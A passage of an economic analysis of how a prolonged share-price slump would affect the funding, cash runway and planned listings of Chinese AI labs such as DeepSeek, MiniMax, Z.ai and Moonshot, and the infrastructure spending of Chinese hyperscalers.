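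The labs therefore depend less on the stock market and more on the hyperscalers' profits. Tencent went from net cash to net debt in the same autumn. If it had to choose, it would probably fund its own data centres rather than make another investment in a rival lab.

Investors may also have backed DeepSeek because they expected to sell their shares after its planned Shanghai listing. In that case, a long stock market slump would still reduce private funding, but later. PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China’s AI Market* (2026) found that investors were cashing out of Chinese AI companies more often again, but only from some companies and mostly through buyers and exchanges in or near China.

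The money already raised will also delay the effect of a slump. At the rate of MiniMax's first-half loss of $293 million, $5 billion would last eight and a half years, and even at ten times that rate it would last ten months. Z.ai and DeepSeek can therefore wait for better prices before raising more. Moonshot is less able to wait, because it was counting on about $3 billion from its Hong Kong listing. But the planned listing date barely changed between July and October, so the fall in share prices had not visibly stopped the listing.

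The $139 billion of capex depends less on the stock market than the labs do. If the four labs spent all 179 billion yuan they raised by August on renting Chinese computing, they would cover 19 percent of that year's infrastructure spending. Hyperscalers and telecom companies would have to fund the rest, mostly from profits and loans. A long fall in share prices would probably first stop weaker labs from training large models, then leave cloud companies with fewer customers for their new servers. Moonshot's listing will be the next good test of whether investors still distinguish between labs in a poor market. They will have shown that they do if Moonshot raises $3 billion at a valuation close to August's $50 billion while Z.ai's shares are still far below their July price.
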